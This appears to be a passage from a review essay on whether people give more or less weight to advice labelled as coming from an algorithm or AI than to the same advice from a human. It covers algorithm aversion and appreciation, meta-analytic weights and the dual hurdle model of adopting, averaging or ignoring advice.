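None of these analyses compares AI advice with the same advice labeled as a person's. Logg and colleagues made that comparison with an estimate of 163 pounds, but the correct answer was 164, so moving further toward the advice almost always improved people's answers. To test whether a machine label causes automation bias, researchers would have to put both labels on wrong advice as well as good advice. If the machine label increased the weight people gave to good and wrong advice equally, they would just be trusting machines more. If it mainly increased the weight they gave to wrong advice they could have checked, the label would be making them less careful, which is different in kind from trusting machines more.

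## How much a machine label changes the average weight

When researchers label the same numbers as advice from a human or from a machine, the machine label sometimes lowers the average weight and sometimes raises it, depending a good deal on which human the machine is compared with. People tend to give experts more weight than machines. They tend to give fellow participants less weight than machines, even when the advice is the average of a large crowd of participants.

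### A financial expert or a statistical model

In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), people forecast stock prices and then adjusted their forecasts after receiving advice. Two groups received the same advice, which gave a single predicted price and a range. One group read that the advice came from a financial expert and the other that it came from a statistical model, each described as making good stock price predictions. The group that read it came from an expert gave it more weight.

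The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues lists 76 students for this experiment and an average weight of 0.34 across the two groups. If the groups were about equal in size, the expert's advice got somewhat more than 0.34 and the model's somewhat less. For the expert's advice to have a weight of 0.5, the model's would have to be about 0.18. The students certainly didn't defer to the model, and they probably discounted the expert's advice too.

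This is a case of algorithm aversion, which means giving a machine's advice less weight than a person's, or choosing it less often. It may not be prejudice, because even though both sources were described as having the same skill, a student could reasonably suppose that a financial expert follows the news about a company while a statistical model only extends its past prices. The students also had no bonus for accuracy, so they lost no money by following the source they liked better.

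### A crowd or an algorithm

Ten years later, Logg and colleagues found the opposite effect, which they named algorithm appreciation. Across three quite different tasks, participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it.

In the first task, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph. In the second, they forecast where ten songs would place on *Billboard*'s weekly Hot 100 chart, after seeing a graph of each song's earlier positions. In the third, they read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted on scales from 1 to 100 how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find this person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. Logg and colleagues chose the third task because it was the most subjective one they could think of.

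A later experiment used the same photograph but attributed the human advice to a single person instead of a crowd. A third group, whose members chose their own advisor, is not part of this comparison. The intervals in the table are calculated from the test statistics that Logg and colleagues report.

| Task | Participants | Human source | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label | Difference (95% interval) |
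|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.25) |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22) |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people in another study | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Person's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) |

The differences are similar, even though one might have expected people to reject an algorithm's view of whether Julia would laugh at a man's jokes. The gap for that question was slightly smaller than for body weight, but the intervals are too wide to show that it was truly smaller.

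If someone first guesses 143 pounds and then sees advice of 163, a weight of 0.30 gives a final guess of 149 pounds, and a weight of 0.45 gives 152. The label therefore changes the final guess by three pounds.

People within each group also differed far more than the two group averages did. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.37 with the algorithm label and 0.35 with the human one, more than twice the gap between the means. If the weights followed a bell curve, a random person from the algorithm group would give the advice more weight than a random person from the human group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Real weights don't follow a bell curve, so this figure is rough, but it does show that the label is a rather weak guide to what a particular person will do.

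It is less clear whether the label made people overvalue the algorithm or whether they were undervaluing the crowd. In the first three rows, both labels referred to an average of many people's estimates, which deserves much more weight than one person's guess. People seem not to appreciate this. When participants saw the same photograph and the same advice of 163 pounds, they gave a weight of 0.30 to the average of a past experiment's participants and 0.35 to a single other participant. The two samples differed (one was recruited online and the other through a university), so the small difference means little, but there is no sign that people gave the average the much greater weight it deserved. The word "algorithm" may have increased the weight people gave the advice mainly by concealing that it came from ordinary people.

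Participants in the first experiment also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely their estimate was to be within 10 pounds of the truth. After the advice, this confidence rose by almost 9 points in the algorithm group and by between 4 and 5 points in the human group. The difference might mean that the label does more than raise the average weight, but it could also just be a consequence of the larger weights, because someone who has moved closer to a source they trust has more reason to be confident.

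The other result is harder to explain as a simple increase. Participants who scored higher on a test of comfort with numbers gave the algorithm's advice more weight (a correlation of 0.21), while in the group given human advice the correlation was −0.12 and not statistically significant. Chance would produce a difference this large between two such groups only about one time in forty or fifty. If the difference is real, comfort with numbers affects reliance on the two sources differently, which would be a small difference of kind. However, Logg and colleagues also checked age, the difficulty people reported and several other factors, and with that many checks, one relationship may well look interesting by chance.

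### What researchers expected

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics, recruited mostly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, to predict the matchmaking result. They showed the academics the materials and explained the weight of advice, including how people usually respond to advice. Academics who made more accurate predictions had a better chance of winning $100.

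On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. People actually gave the algorithm's advice more weight, by about the same amount. Graduate students and senior researchers made almost the same mistake.

The experts in judgment who confidently predicted aversion may also have read it into earlier studies that found something narrower, such as people preferring their own judgment to an algorithm's. Their failed prediction doesn't show that appreciation is the general rule, because it concerned a single experiment that compared the algorithm with 48 strangers. They might have been right if the comparison had been with a matchmaker who had twenty years of experience.

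### Algorithms that make mistakes

Participants in all these experiments knew almost nothing about how well the algorithm performed, so their appreciation may be only a good first impression that would disappear once they saw the algorithm make a mistake.

In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues (2026) studied whether human input to an algorithm's advice would reduce people's aversion to it. In two preregistered studies, they gave all participants identical advice and varied only the label. They also showed participants feedback that the algorithm performed well but not perfectly. They expected aversion under these conditions.

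People discounted advice less when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labeled as coming from a human. Advice attributed to both got no more weight than advice attributed to the algorithm alone, across several ways of describing the combination. Believing that an algorithm had played some part seems to have been enough to make people give the advice more weight.

The researchers had planned the studies around the opposite effect, so this is stronger evidence than a result they had hoped for. The abstract of their conference talk gives the direction of the difference but no weights, so appreciation may have survived feedback in a weaker form, with a smaller gap than the one of about 0.15 that Logg and colleagues found.

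### Chatbots and other AI advisors

Logg and colleagues had 226 people write down a definition of "algorithm". Most came from the repeated photograph experiment, and the rest were MBA students. The largest group, 42%, described mathematics, an equation or a calculation. People may hold different beliefs about a chatbot that writes fluent paragraphs.

Experiments with such advisors have found smaller or less consistent label effects. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions from 25 academic subjects, received advice from a GPT model and could then change their answers. Some were told that the advisor was an "AI chatbot" and others that it was a human "expert". Neither the label nor the correctness of the advice made a significant difference to the weight students gave it, so they apparently had trouble telling good advice from bad. With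 118 students, a difference of a few hundredths between the labels would be easy to miss. But unlike those in Önkal and colleagues' study, these students evidently didn't give much more weight to advice labelled as an expert's.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, compared AI suggestions with equivalent suggestions from a group of peers, using more than 1,100 crowdworkers and several tasks. Whether participants used the advice at all depended on whether they believed people or AI systems perform better at the task. Those who did use it used it similarly under either label. This suggests that a machine label has no fixed effect on the average weight, but should raise it on tasks that people think machines are good at and lower it on others.

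*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP means "data-generating process") plots data that the same team published in 2022. People stated a belief, received advice labeled as human or AI, and stated their belief again. The pattern of revision looked similar under both labels. The paper calls this only suggestive and adds that the comparison may depend on the participant's gender. The 2021 and 2022 results are not two independent confirmations, since they come from one research program.

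The source of advice also seems to matter little when people choose it themselves. In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people making geopolitical forecasts could ask for advice from a human, an algorithm or a combination of the two. They tended to choose the combination, but they revised their forecasts no differently whichever source they chose. This result can't replace an experiment that assigns labels at random, because people who ask for an algorithm's advice presumably think well of algorithms, while those who distrust them choose another source. We might therefore expect equal weights even if the public were divided over algorithms.

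In newer experiments, participants may not believe advice labeled as human really comes from a person, a problem that hardly existed in 2009. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chatted with an advisor before deciding how to divide money for a donation. Everyone advised by a language model recognized it as one, but only 64% of those advised by a real person believed their advisor was human.

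If the same share of participants in a judge-advisor experiment disbelieved a human label and responded as if the advice came from a machine, a true gap of 0.15 between the labels would appear as about 0.10. Such doubt would shrink both measured appreciation and measured aversion. The loss may well be smaller in practice, because a line of text gives people fewer clues than a conversation, but researchers should at least ask participants whether they thought the advice came from a person or a machine.

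The same experiment is less informative about reliance. Participants rated the language model's advice more highly, but their donations did not differ by type of advisor, or from those of a group that received no advice. If advice did not change the average donation, there was little reliance to compare. The advisors also recommended nearly the same average amounts (£36.70 for the language model and £35.90 for the humans), so donations would have been similar even if every participant had followed the advice exactly.

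### An expert, a peer or a crowd

The choice of human could explain much of the disagreement between these results. In *Who is the Expert?*, Hou and Jung (2021) listed how earlier studies had described the human and the algorithm. Of the ten entries that showed algorithm aversion, nine described the human as qualified or as an expert, for example as a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person". The tenth compared a human driver with a computer that drives. Of the eight entries that showed algorithm appreciation, six used ordinary participants or a crowd as the human source.

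The other two, though exceptions, also fit the idea that people favor whichever source sounds more competent. One compared "a human" with "an expert system", so the word "expert" described the machine. In the other, the human was an expert, a doctor, but participants were told that the doctor had a 75% success rate and the computer system had a 95% success rate.

This list can't settle the question, because five of the six entries with ordinary participants come from Logg and colleagues, whose experiments differ from the others in more than the choice of human adviser. Many of the aversion studies also measured preferences or moral approval rather than how far people moved toward advice. A patient may want a physician to make the decision and still place considerable trust in a computer's estimate of the risk.

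Hou and Jung therefore tested the idea in two almost identical experiments, changing only the descriptions of the human and the algorithm. One experiment produced algorithm appreciation and the other produced algorithm aversion. In both, participants' ratings of each source's competence statistically accounted for the effect. Those ratings are weaker evidence than the reversal, since a description that makes an advisor seem competent may also make them seem likeable or familiar. But the reversal shows that neither appreciation nor aversion is a fixed response to machines.

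*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* compared all three kinds of advisor in one task. Students read news articles that mixed human writing with text generated by the language model GPT-2, and estimated what proportion a human had written. They then received an estimate from ChatGPT, other students or linguistic experts. They relied more on both ChatGPT and the experts than on their peers. Results for experts versus ChatGPT varied between rounds of the experiment, but in the additional experiment of 2025 students relied more on the experts.

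Here the estimates came from the actual sources, so some of the difference in weight could reflect differences in the estimates themselves. But the ranking of experts, then ChatGPT, then peers is what one would predict if people give more weight to sources they expect to be more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that people give a peer a weight of 0.30, an algorithm 0.40 and an expert 0.50. A researcher who compares the algorithm with the peer will report appreciation, and one who compares it with the expert will report aversion. Both results will be correct, but neither will show that people treat advice differently because it comes from a machine.

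Önkal and colleagues' result fits this account less well. They told participants that the expert and the statistical model were equally skilled, but participants still gave the model less weight. Either participants doubted the claim more when it was about a model, or they objected to machines for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In 2023, students gave a chatbot and an expert similar weights, which suggests that any such objection is not universal, but they were answering academic questions rather than forecasting stocks, and fourteen years had passed.

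### Comparing with the usual range for advice

If machine labels act mainly through expected quality, people should give a machine's advice about as much weight as they give some human advisor's. For comparison, Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis found an overall average weight of 0.39 across studies with 17,296 participants in total. The researchers also coded whether the information about the advisor suggested low, neutral or high quality, and this was the only characteristic that still predicted the overall weight after they controlled for the other plausible ones.

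Studies that find little advice-taking may be less likely to be published, so Bailey and colleagues also estimated what the averages would be if the apparently missing studies were added.

| Quality suggested by the description | Average weight | Average after adding missing studies (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.32 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.36) |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 (0.33 to 0.39) |
| High | 0.48 | 0.41 (0.36 to 0.47) |

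Logg and colleagues found weights of 0.37, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.50 for four algorithm labels, and 0.34 for the algorithm label in their experiment with 314 earlier participants. All but the 0.50 lie between 0.32 and 0.48. Liu and Sinchaisri's average ratios for two AI labels, 0.38 and 0.41, are also in this range. The machine label therefore doesn't seem to produce extraordinary reliance.

The weights for human advice are more surprising. In the same five experiments by Logg and colleagues, advice labeled as human received weights of 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.35. Four of these are below the average for advisors whose descriptions suggest low quality, although three of the five labels described a crowd. Bailey and colleagues treat a description of advice as the average of several people's estimates as a sign of high quality, and they cite Logg and colleagues as an example. By that standard,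 advice from a crowd should receive a weight of about 0.48. Compared with other experiments, the results of Logg and colleagues seem to reflect unusually little weight on advice from crowds more than unusual trust in algorithms.

The effect of a machine label is also about the same size as the effect of describing a human advisor as high-quality rather than low-quality. Changing the label from human to algorithm raised the weight by 0.12 to 0.16 in the four experiments in the earlier table. The change from a low-quality to a high-quality description corresponds to an increase of 0.16, or 0.12 after the adjustment for missing studies. This similarity is probably the best argument from average weights that automation bias and human advice-taking differ in degree rather than in kind.

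The range covers advice from algorithms as well as people. Bailey and colleagues count an algorithm's output as advice, and their data include the experiments by Logg and colleagues and by Önkal and colleagues. For each of these experiments, they list one weight that combines both labels. Logg and colleagues' first experiment, for example, appears as 0.38, which is midway between its weights for the two labels, 0.45 and 0.30. The meta-analysis can't estimate the effect of the label because its predictors don't include whether the advisor was a person or a machine. Including algorithms probably changes the range only slightly, since they were involved in a small share of the 129 datasets, but comparing Logg and colleagues' weights with the range still means comparing them with a figure based partly on the same data.

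A more serious problem is that the range is much wider than the three averages suggest. Weights in individual datasets run from 0.11, for German students who estimated calories, to 0.75, for young children who decided how much to feed some animals. The variation that Bailey and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 for the underlying weights, so about 95% of them should lie between 0.07 and 0.71. Almost any weight for a machine's advice would fall in that range, so finding one there gives the argument little support.

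The task can also affect the weight more than the label does. When the advisor's description was neutral, people gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones. Song rankings and romantic attraction are uncertain questions, but people gave the algorithm's advice on them weights of only 0.37 and 0.38. Those weights look like algorithm aversion next to 0.55, but they clearly show algorithm appreciation when compared with the weights for advice labeled as human in the same experiment. The comparison within the experiment is much more trustworthy because the participants, questions and advice were the same.

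Comparing results within a single task helps somewhat. Bailey and colleagues list thirteen other datasets in which people estimated weights, from research that was mostly or entirely about human advisors. The average weight of advice in these datasets ranges from 0.32 to 0.69, with a median of 0.47. When Logg and colleagues used this task, advice labelled as an algorithm's averaged 0.45 and 0.50, on either side of that median. Advice labelled as human averaged 0.30, lower than all thirteen, and 0.35, lower than ten of them. So the conclusion from the wider range also holds in this narrower one, although the thirteen datasets still differ in their advisors, incentives and participants. Some come from experiments on emotions or anxiety, for instance, which could have raised or lowered the weight of advice for reasons unrelated to the advisor.

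Even if people gave machine and human advice the same average weight, they could do so for different reasons. To test whether expected quality affects both in the same way, researchers would need to vary both the label and the described quality in one experiment, with the same advice throughout. If a strong track record added 0.10 to the weight of advice from either source, that would support a difference of degree far better than overlapping averages do. If it added weight only to the person's advice, expected quality could not be the whole explanation. Hou and Jung's third experiment, which compared different descriptions of people and of algorithms, comes closest to this design. They concluded from it that the choice of descriptions could explain the conflicting results of earlier studies.

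## Whether people adopt, average or ignore advice

In experiments by Logg and colleagues, labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the average weight of advice by around 0.15. This increase could have come from people moving a little further toward every piece of advice, or from a few more people replacing their own estimates with the algorithm's.

### Equal averages and unequal errors

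Two people can have the same average weight of advice, 0.4, but use advice differently. An averager always moves 40% of the way toward the advice, while a chooser adopts it fully in four cases out of ten and ignores it in the rest. If both were right beforehand and the advice is off by 100, the averager ends up off by 40 every time, while the chooser is off by 100 in four cases out of ten and right in the rest. The average error is 40 for both, but if the number is a drug dose, ten errors of 40 may do much less harm than four errors of 100.

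Squaring the errors gives the large ones more influence. The mean squared error is then 1,600 for the averager and 4,000 for the chooser. If the chooser can't tell which estimate is better, the difference depends only on the average weight, w, and the gap between the two estimates:

chooser's squared error − averager's squared error = w(1 − w) × (advice − first estimate)²

With a weight of 0.4 and a gap of 100, the difference is 2,400, wherever the truth lies.

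When errors are not squared, averaging has an advantage only if the truth lies between the two estimates, which researchers call bracketing. Suppose the first estimate is 50 too low and the advice is 50 too high. The averager ends up 10 too low, while the chooser is off by 50 whichever estimate they pick. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, explains that the more often two people's estimates bracket the truth, the more they gain from averaging.

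Choosing one estimate can still beat averaging for someone who can tell which is closer to the truth, but that takes considerable skill. Suppose the judge and the advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. An even average halves the judge's squared error, while always choosing the closer estimate cuts it by 64%. To match averaging, the judge has to choose the closer estimate about 89% of the time, assuming that large differences in accuracy are as hard to spot as small ones.

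### Three peaks

In *Strategies for revising judgment*, Soll and Larrick (2009) examined whether people average two opinions or choose one when they revise numerical estimates, such as the average salary of a business school's graduates. They plotted the individual weights instead of reporting only the mean. The distribution had peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which means that people often kept their own estimate, averaged it with the advisor's or adopted the advisor's.

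Soll and Larrick also built a model, PAR, to work out when each strategy is more accurate. It is named for its three factors, which are the judge's probability of identifying the better estimate, the difference in accuracy between judge and advisor, and the redundancy, or overlap, of their errors. Choosing works best when one party is clearly better and the judge knows which. Averaging works best when the two are about equally good and err in different directions. Soll and Larrick found that people took too little account of these conditions and often chose when they should have averaged. In 2015, Bednarik and Schultze knew of no formal model other than PAR for the best use of advice when judge and advisor differ in ability.

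The peaks complicate the usual account of egocentric discounting. Someone who ignores advice in 40% of cases and averages evenly in the other 60% has a mean weight of 0.30, which is about the typical figure. This person doesn't undervalue the advice they use, but they often use none. Telling them to give advice more weight might do little good if the problem is getting them to consider it. Similarly, the average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found doesn't mean that people typically move 39% of the way toward the advice.

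A plot that pools everyone's answers can't show which people produced the peaks. Some people may always either adopt or ignore the advice while others always average, or everyone may do both on different questions. In either case, a comparison of human and machine labels should include how often people give each response as well as how far they move toward the advice.

### The dual hurdle model

In 2022, the psychologist Mark Himmelstein published the dual hurdle model, a statistical model that divides each response to advice into two steps. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. If they compromise, they then choose how much weight to give the advice, between 0 and 1.

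The first step uses a score d for declining and a score a for adopting. Compromising is the reference response, with a score of 0. The model turns the scores into probabilities, where exp(d) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power d:

chance of declining = exp(d) / (1 + exp(d) + exp(a))

chance of adopting = exp(a) / (1 + exp(d) + exp(a))

chance of compromising = 1 / (1 + exp(d) + exp(a))

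Each score adds up the effects of the factors the researcher is studying, such as the source label or the advisor's competence. A label can therefore raise the chance of adopting advice without changing the score for declining it.

For the second step, the model draws the weight from a beta distribution, a family of curves that lie between 0 and 1:

weight in a compromise ~ Beta(φm, φ(1 − m))

Here m is the average weight among compromises, and φ determines how closely the weights cluster around it. If m is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.19 when φ is 4 and 0.07 when φ is 40. Both m and φ can also depend on the label. The model calculates m as 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) and φ as exp(t), where s and t are further sums of effects. This keeps m between 0 and 1 and φ positive.

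The overall mean combines the two steps:

mean weight = chance of adopting + chance of compromising × m

The model can separate different ways of reaching the same mean weight. Suppose that when the advice comes from a person, the score is −0.69 for declining and −1.25 for adopting, and m, the weight in compromises, is 0.25. These invented values give a mean weight of 0.30. A machine label could raise the mean to 0.45, the same change as in Logg and colleagues' first experiment, in at least two ways. It could add 1 to the score for adopting or roughly double m.

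| Label and effect | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Average weight in a compromise | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 28% | 16% | 56% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Machine, more adoption | 22% | 34% | 44% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Machine, larger compromises | 28% | 16% | 56% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

(In this example, a label that only stopped people from declining could not have produced the whole change. Even if nobody declined, the mean would rise only to 0.42.)

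The two machine rows would look the same in a standard analysis. If the judges' initial estimates were right and the machine's advice was off by 100, the average error would be 45 in both rows, but 34% of judges would end up off by the full 100 in one row and 16% in the other. Someone trying to prevent serious commission errors would therefore want to know which row better describes what judges actually do.

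The model depends on correctly sorting responses into declining, adopting and compromising, which is not always easy. A beta distribution can't produce a weight below 0 or above 1, so researchers first have to truncate such weights to 0 or 1, which makes them count as declining or adopting. Rounding can also put a response in the wrong category. Suppose a judge starts at 150, reads advice of 163 and decides to accept it, but prefers round numbers. If the judge answers 165, the weight is truncated to 1 and the response counts as adopting. If the judge answers 160, the weight is 0.77 and the response counts as compromising, although the judge meant to accept the advice in both cases.

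### Which step the machine label changes

Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to data from Logg and colleagues and found that the label affected whether people declined, adopted or compromised, but not how much weight they gave the advice when they compromised. People were more likely to adopt the advice outright when they thought it came from an algorithm. The "more adoption" row therefore describes the result better than the table's other machine row, although the poster doesn't give the size of the increase.

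The result held for experts as well as laypeople, which is surprising because the experts' average weights for the two labels were about equal. If experts adopted the algorithm's advice more often, either the increase was too small to affect the mean noticeably or something else offset it. For example, some experts might have adopted the algorithm's advice while others rejected it, leaving the averages for the two labels about equal.

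The model also detected algorithm appreciation that Himmelstein and Budescu had missed in the original analysis of their own forecasting data. It appeared in the first step, for forecasts about the more distant future. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), the original article on those data, found that people's stated preference for one source did not affect how persuasive they found its advice. A manager who says she prefers human advisors may therefore be as likely as her colleagues to copy a figure from a program.

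Vodrahalli and colleagues also separated whether people used advice from how far they moved, using a different method. Participants chose between two answers, such as whether a painting was Baroque or Romantic, by marking their confidence on a slider between them. They then saw advice with an icon of a person or a computer, and could move the slider. Under both icons, the advice came from the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, with some random changes, and everyone read that their source was 80% accurate. The researchers counted the advice as used if the person moved the slider by at least the width of its knob, or 3.5% of the scale.

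| Task | Source participants expected to do better | Moved after human advice | Moved after AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of a painting | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City in a photograph | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income from census details | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm in online comments | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The AI label made people about six percentage points more likely to revise their estimates on three tasks and about six points less likely on the fourth. Among those who revised, the distribution of weights given to the advice did not differ significantly between the labels on any task. A one-standard-deviation increase in people's expectation that their own source would do better raised the odds of revising by about 28% but had no detectable effect on how far they moved.

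These effects are small. If people who moved toward the advice went halfway on average, six more people in a hundred moving would raise the mean weight of advice by only 0.03. Two further groups of about 200 people each, in the UK and Asia, repeated the painting and sarcasm tasks, and the label again made no detectable difference to how people used advice once they had decided to use it. Among 37 dermatologists judging whether to biopsy a skin lesion, the label made almost no difference even to how often they moved (29.7% of cases with the AI label and 29.8% with the human one), although a sample this small could easily miss a difference of a few points.

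In both analyses, therefore, the label has its effect in the first step, but the effect differs. In the data from Logg and colleagues, the label mainly increased full adoption. In the data from Vodrahalli and colleagues, it changed how many people moved at all, and full adoption doesn't seem to have made up a larger share of the moves. The difference may come from the response scale. People can simply copy advice of 163 pounds. But someone who is 70% sure that a painting is Baroque, and hears that an advisor is 80% sure, may reasonably treat the agreement as further evidence and move to 90%. That is a weight of 2, and it's unclear whether to call it adoption.

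### Averaging with machines

Love and colleagues found that people can rely on a machine without handing it the decision, though the emphasis on adoption may suggest otherwise. Each of the 89 participants in their slider experiment judged 110 displays and got a recommendation for most of them. Because each person answered so many similar questions, the researchers could study each one separately, whereas most researchers have only a few answers per person and have to pool them.

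The study compared three models of how far each participant's second answer moved toward the recommendation. In one, the person moved a constant share of the way; in the other two, that share grew or shrank as the recommendation got further from the first answer. The study fitted the models separately to the period before the recommendations became less accurate and the period after their accuracy recovered. The constant-share model best described 77 participants in at least one period and 36 in both. The growing-share model best described four people in both periods, and the shrinking-share model best described nobody in both.

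Love and colleagues conclude that most people used a simple averaging strategy. Their comparison supports this only indirectly, because none of the three models described a person who switches between adopting advice and ignoring it. Someone who switched at random, adopting advice 40% of the time and otherwise ignoring it, would also move 40% of the way on average at every distance, so the constant-share model would probably still fit best of the three. A constant share also describes people who adopt every recommendation, since their share is 1.

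The lack of peaks at 0 and 1 in the raw weights is better evidence for averaging. Imprecise mouse movements could have blurred such peaks, but the peaks should still have been visible when recommendations were far from the first answer, because a small slip then had less effect on the weight. Love and colleagues also found little in the individual plots to suggest that people were mixing strategies.

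Participants gave the machine's advice about the right weight when it was poor but far too little when it was accurate, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial. Their mean truncated weight was 0.57 while the recommendations were very accurate, 0.32 when the recommendations became poor and 0.46 after they recovered. The best weights would have been roughly 0.95, 0.3 and 0.95, based on the average errors that Love and colleagues report and assuming that participants' own errors were independent and followed a bell curve.

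Comparing this result with Soll and Larrick's doesn't establish that people average their answers with a machine's but choose between their own and another person's, which would be the opposite of what automation bias suggests. Love and colleagues had no group that received the same recommendations labeled as a person's. They didn't even tell participants where the recommendations came from, though people doing an online task with perfectly regular timing presumably guessed that it was a computer. Soll and Larrick also asked a variety of questions and gave no feedback after each one, which Love and colleagues suggest may have left people with no reason to settle on one strategy. People who answer a hundred nearly identical questions and see every result may well settle on one, whoever advises them.

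### When a steady weight is a mistake

A person who always gives advice the same weight avoids the largest errors of someone who either adopts or ignores it entirely, but can't rely more on good advice than on bad. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) studied this problem in cases where an algorithm predicts better than people on average, but a person sometimes has information the algorithm lacks.

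For example, suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas and 100 pairs of sunglasses, while the shopkeeper predicts 160 of each. The shopkeeper knows about an outdoor festival on what should be a rainy day, which the algorithm has no data on, and the shop does sell 160 umbrellas. The shopkeeper's prediction for sunglasses is only a hunch, and the shop sells 100 pairs. A shopkeeper who always splits the difference predicts 130 for both and is off by 30 each time. The right weights on the algorithm's predictions are 0 for umbrellas and 1 for sunglasses, so the shopkeeper's average weight of 0.5 is correct even though both forecasts are wrong.

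Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong predicted that people tend to give an algorithm's advice a constant weight whether or not they have valuable information of their own, which they call naïve advice weighting. They asked participants to forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and participants did lean toward a constant weight. They followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

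In a second experiment, participants could see which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This helped them judge when to depart from its predictions and reduced their error by 25%. For instance, a shopkeeper who knows the algorithm already uses the weather forecast has no reason to correct for rain. In a third experiment, an intervention encouraged people to stop weighting the two predictions and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's. It reduced error by 34%.

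These results weaken the link between full adoption and automation bias. The shopkeeper who predicts 130 umbrellas never adopts the algorithm's figure, but its advice still leads to an error that knowing about the festival should have prevented. But the error came from a rule that people could apply to any advisor. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied advice from algorithms, so people may be just as rigid with a colleague's forecast.

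### How common adoption is

A much larger analysis suggests that full adoption is fairly uncommon in general. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) applied the dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies and found that compromising was the most common response overall. Responses varied greatly between studies and participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

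The meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues covered more datasets, but it combined average weights, which can't show whether people adopted advice more often or moved further toward it when they compromised. Helmer and colleagues modeled individual responses, so they could have tested whether people adopt advice from machines more often than advice from humans. They report no such comparison in their conference abstract, and they don't list the type of advisor among the features of the situation and study design that affect responses. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that machine labels mainly increase adoption rests largely on the reanalysis of Logg and colleagues' data.

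The low rate of adoption also makes that reanalysis easier to misread. If adoption doubled from 2% to 4%, the mean weight would rise by at most 0.02. In the invented table, adoption had to rise by 18 percentage points to produce the whole change in mean weight from 0.30 to 0.45. An increase that large would be important evidence, but a doubling from a very low rate might not matter much.

### Adoption and the replacement of judgment

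If people adopt advice more often when it comes from a machine, their reliance on machines may differ in kind from their reliance on people. In Mosier and Skitka's sense of automation bias, the aid replaces a person's own checking. Adopting advice likewise replaces a person's own estimate, which a compromise still uses. If a machine label leads more people to adopt the advice but leaves compromises unchanged, its effect is not simply a slight increase in everyone's trust.

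Another reanalysis by Himmelstein and Budescu, of Schultze and colleagues' experiments on distances between European capitals, supports this argument. They found that egocentric discounting came mainly from the second step, because people who compromised gave the advice too little weight. If labelling advice as a machine's simply reduced this discounting, people should make larger compromises with machines. Instead, the change in Logg and colleagues' data was in the first step. However, the two sets of data come from different tasks, and discounting might have been concentrated in a different step if both had used the same questions.

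One reply is that people sometimes adopt human advice too. On this view, every response to machine-labelled advice also occurs with human advice, and the label changes how often each occurs. The sarcasm task of Vodrahalli and colleagues fits this reply well, because people were more likely to use the advice when it was labelled as human. If a machine label triggered a special response, it would be odd for a human label to have the same effect on a task people are supposed to be better at.

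A small difference in expected accuracy can also cause a large change in the weight a person gives to advice. Suppose a person can either average evenly or adopt the advice, and believes that a human advisor's error variance is 40% of their own. Averaging leaves a squared error of 35% of their own, which is better than the 40% from adopting. If the person believes that an algorithm's error variance is 30% of their own, averaging leaves 32.5% and adopting leaves 30%, so adopting is better. The weight therefore rises from 0.5 to 1, as it would for a human advisor whom the person believed to be as accurate as the algorithm.

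People who adopt advice may still have checked it. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the choice in the first step as low in effort and averaging as high in effort, but the weights don't measure effort. A participant who looks at the photograph again, decides that 163 pounds is plausible after all and accepts it has a weight of 1, and so does one who copies the figure without thinking. Only the second resembles what Mosier and Skitka described, and even that participant, unlike the cockpit operators, had to make an estimate before seeing the advice.

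The reply seems more convincing for now, mainly because people might adopt a human expert's advice as often as an algorithm's. Researchers could test this by giving a person and an algorithm the same excellent track record and comparing the full pattern of responses. If adoption rose equally for both, the machine label would not make people especially likely to replace their own judgment. If people instead made larger compromises toward the human's advice but adopted the algorithm's more often, they would be using the two sources differently, even if the average weights were identical.

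## How errors, difficulty, distance and expertise change the weight

If reliance on machines and reliance on people differ only in degree, a mistake should reduce a program's influence about as much as it reduces a colleague's. Other circumstances, such as a harder question or advice further from the first estimate, should also change the influence of both by similar amounts.

### Interactions between label and circumstance

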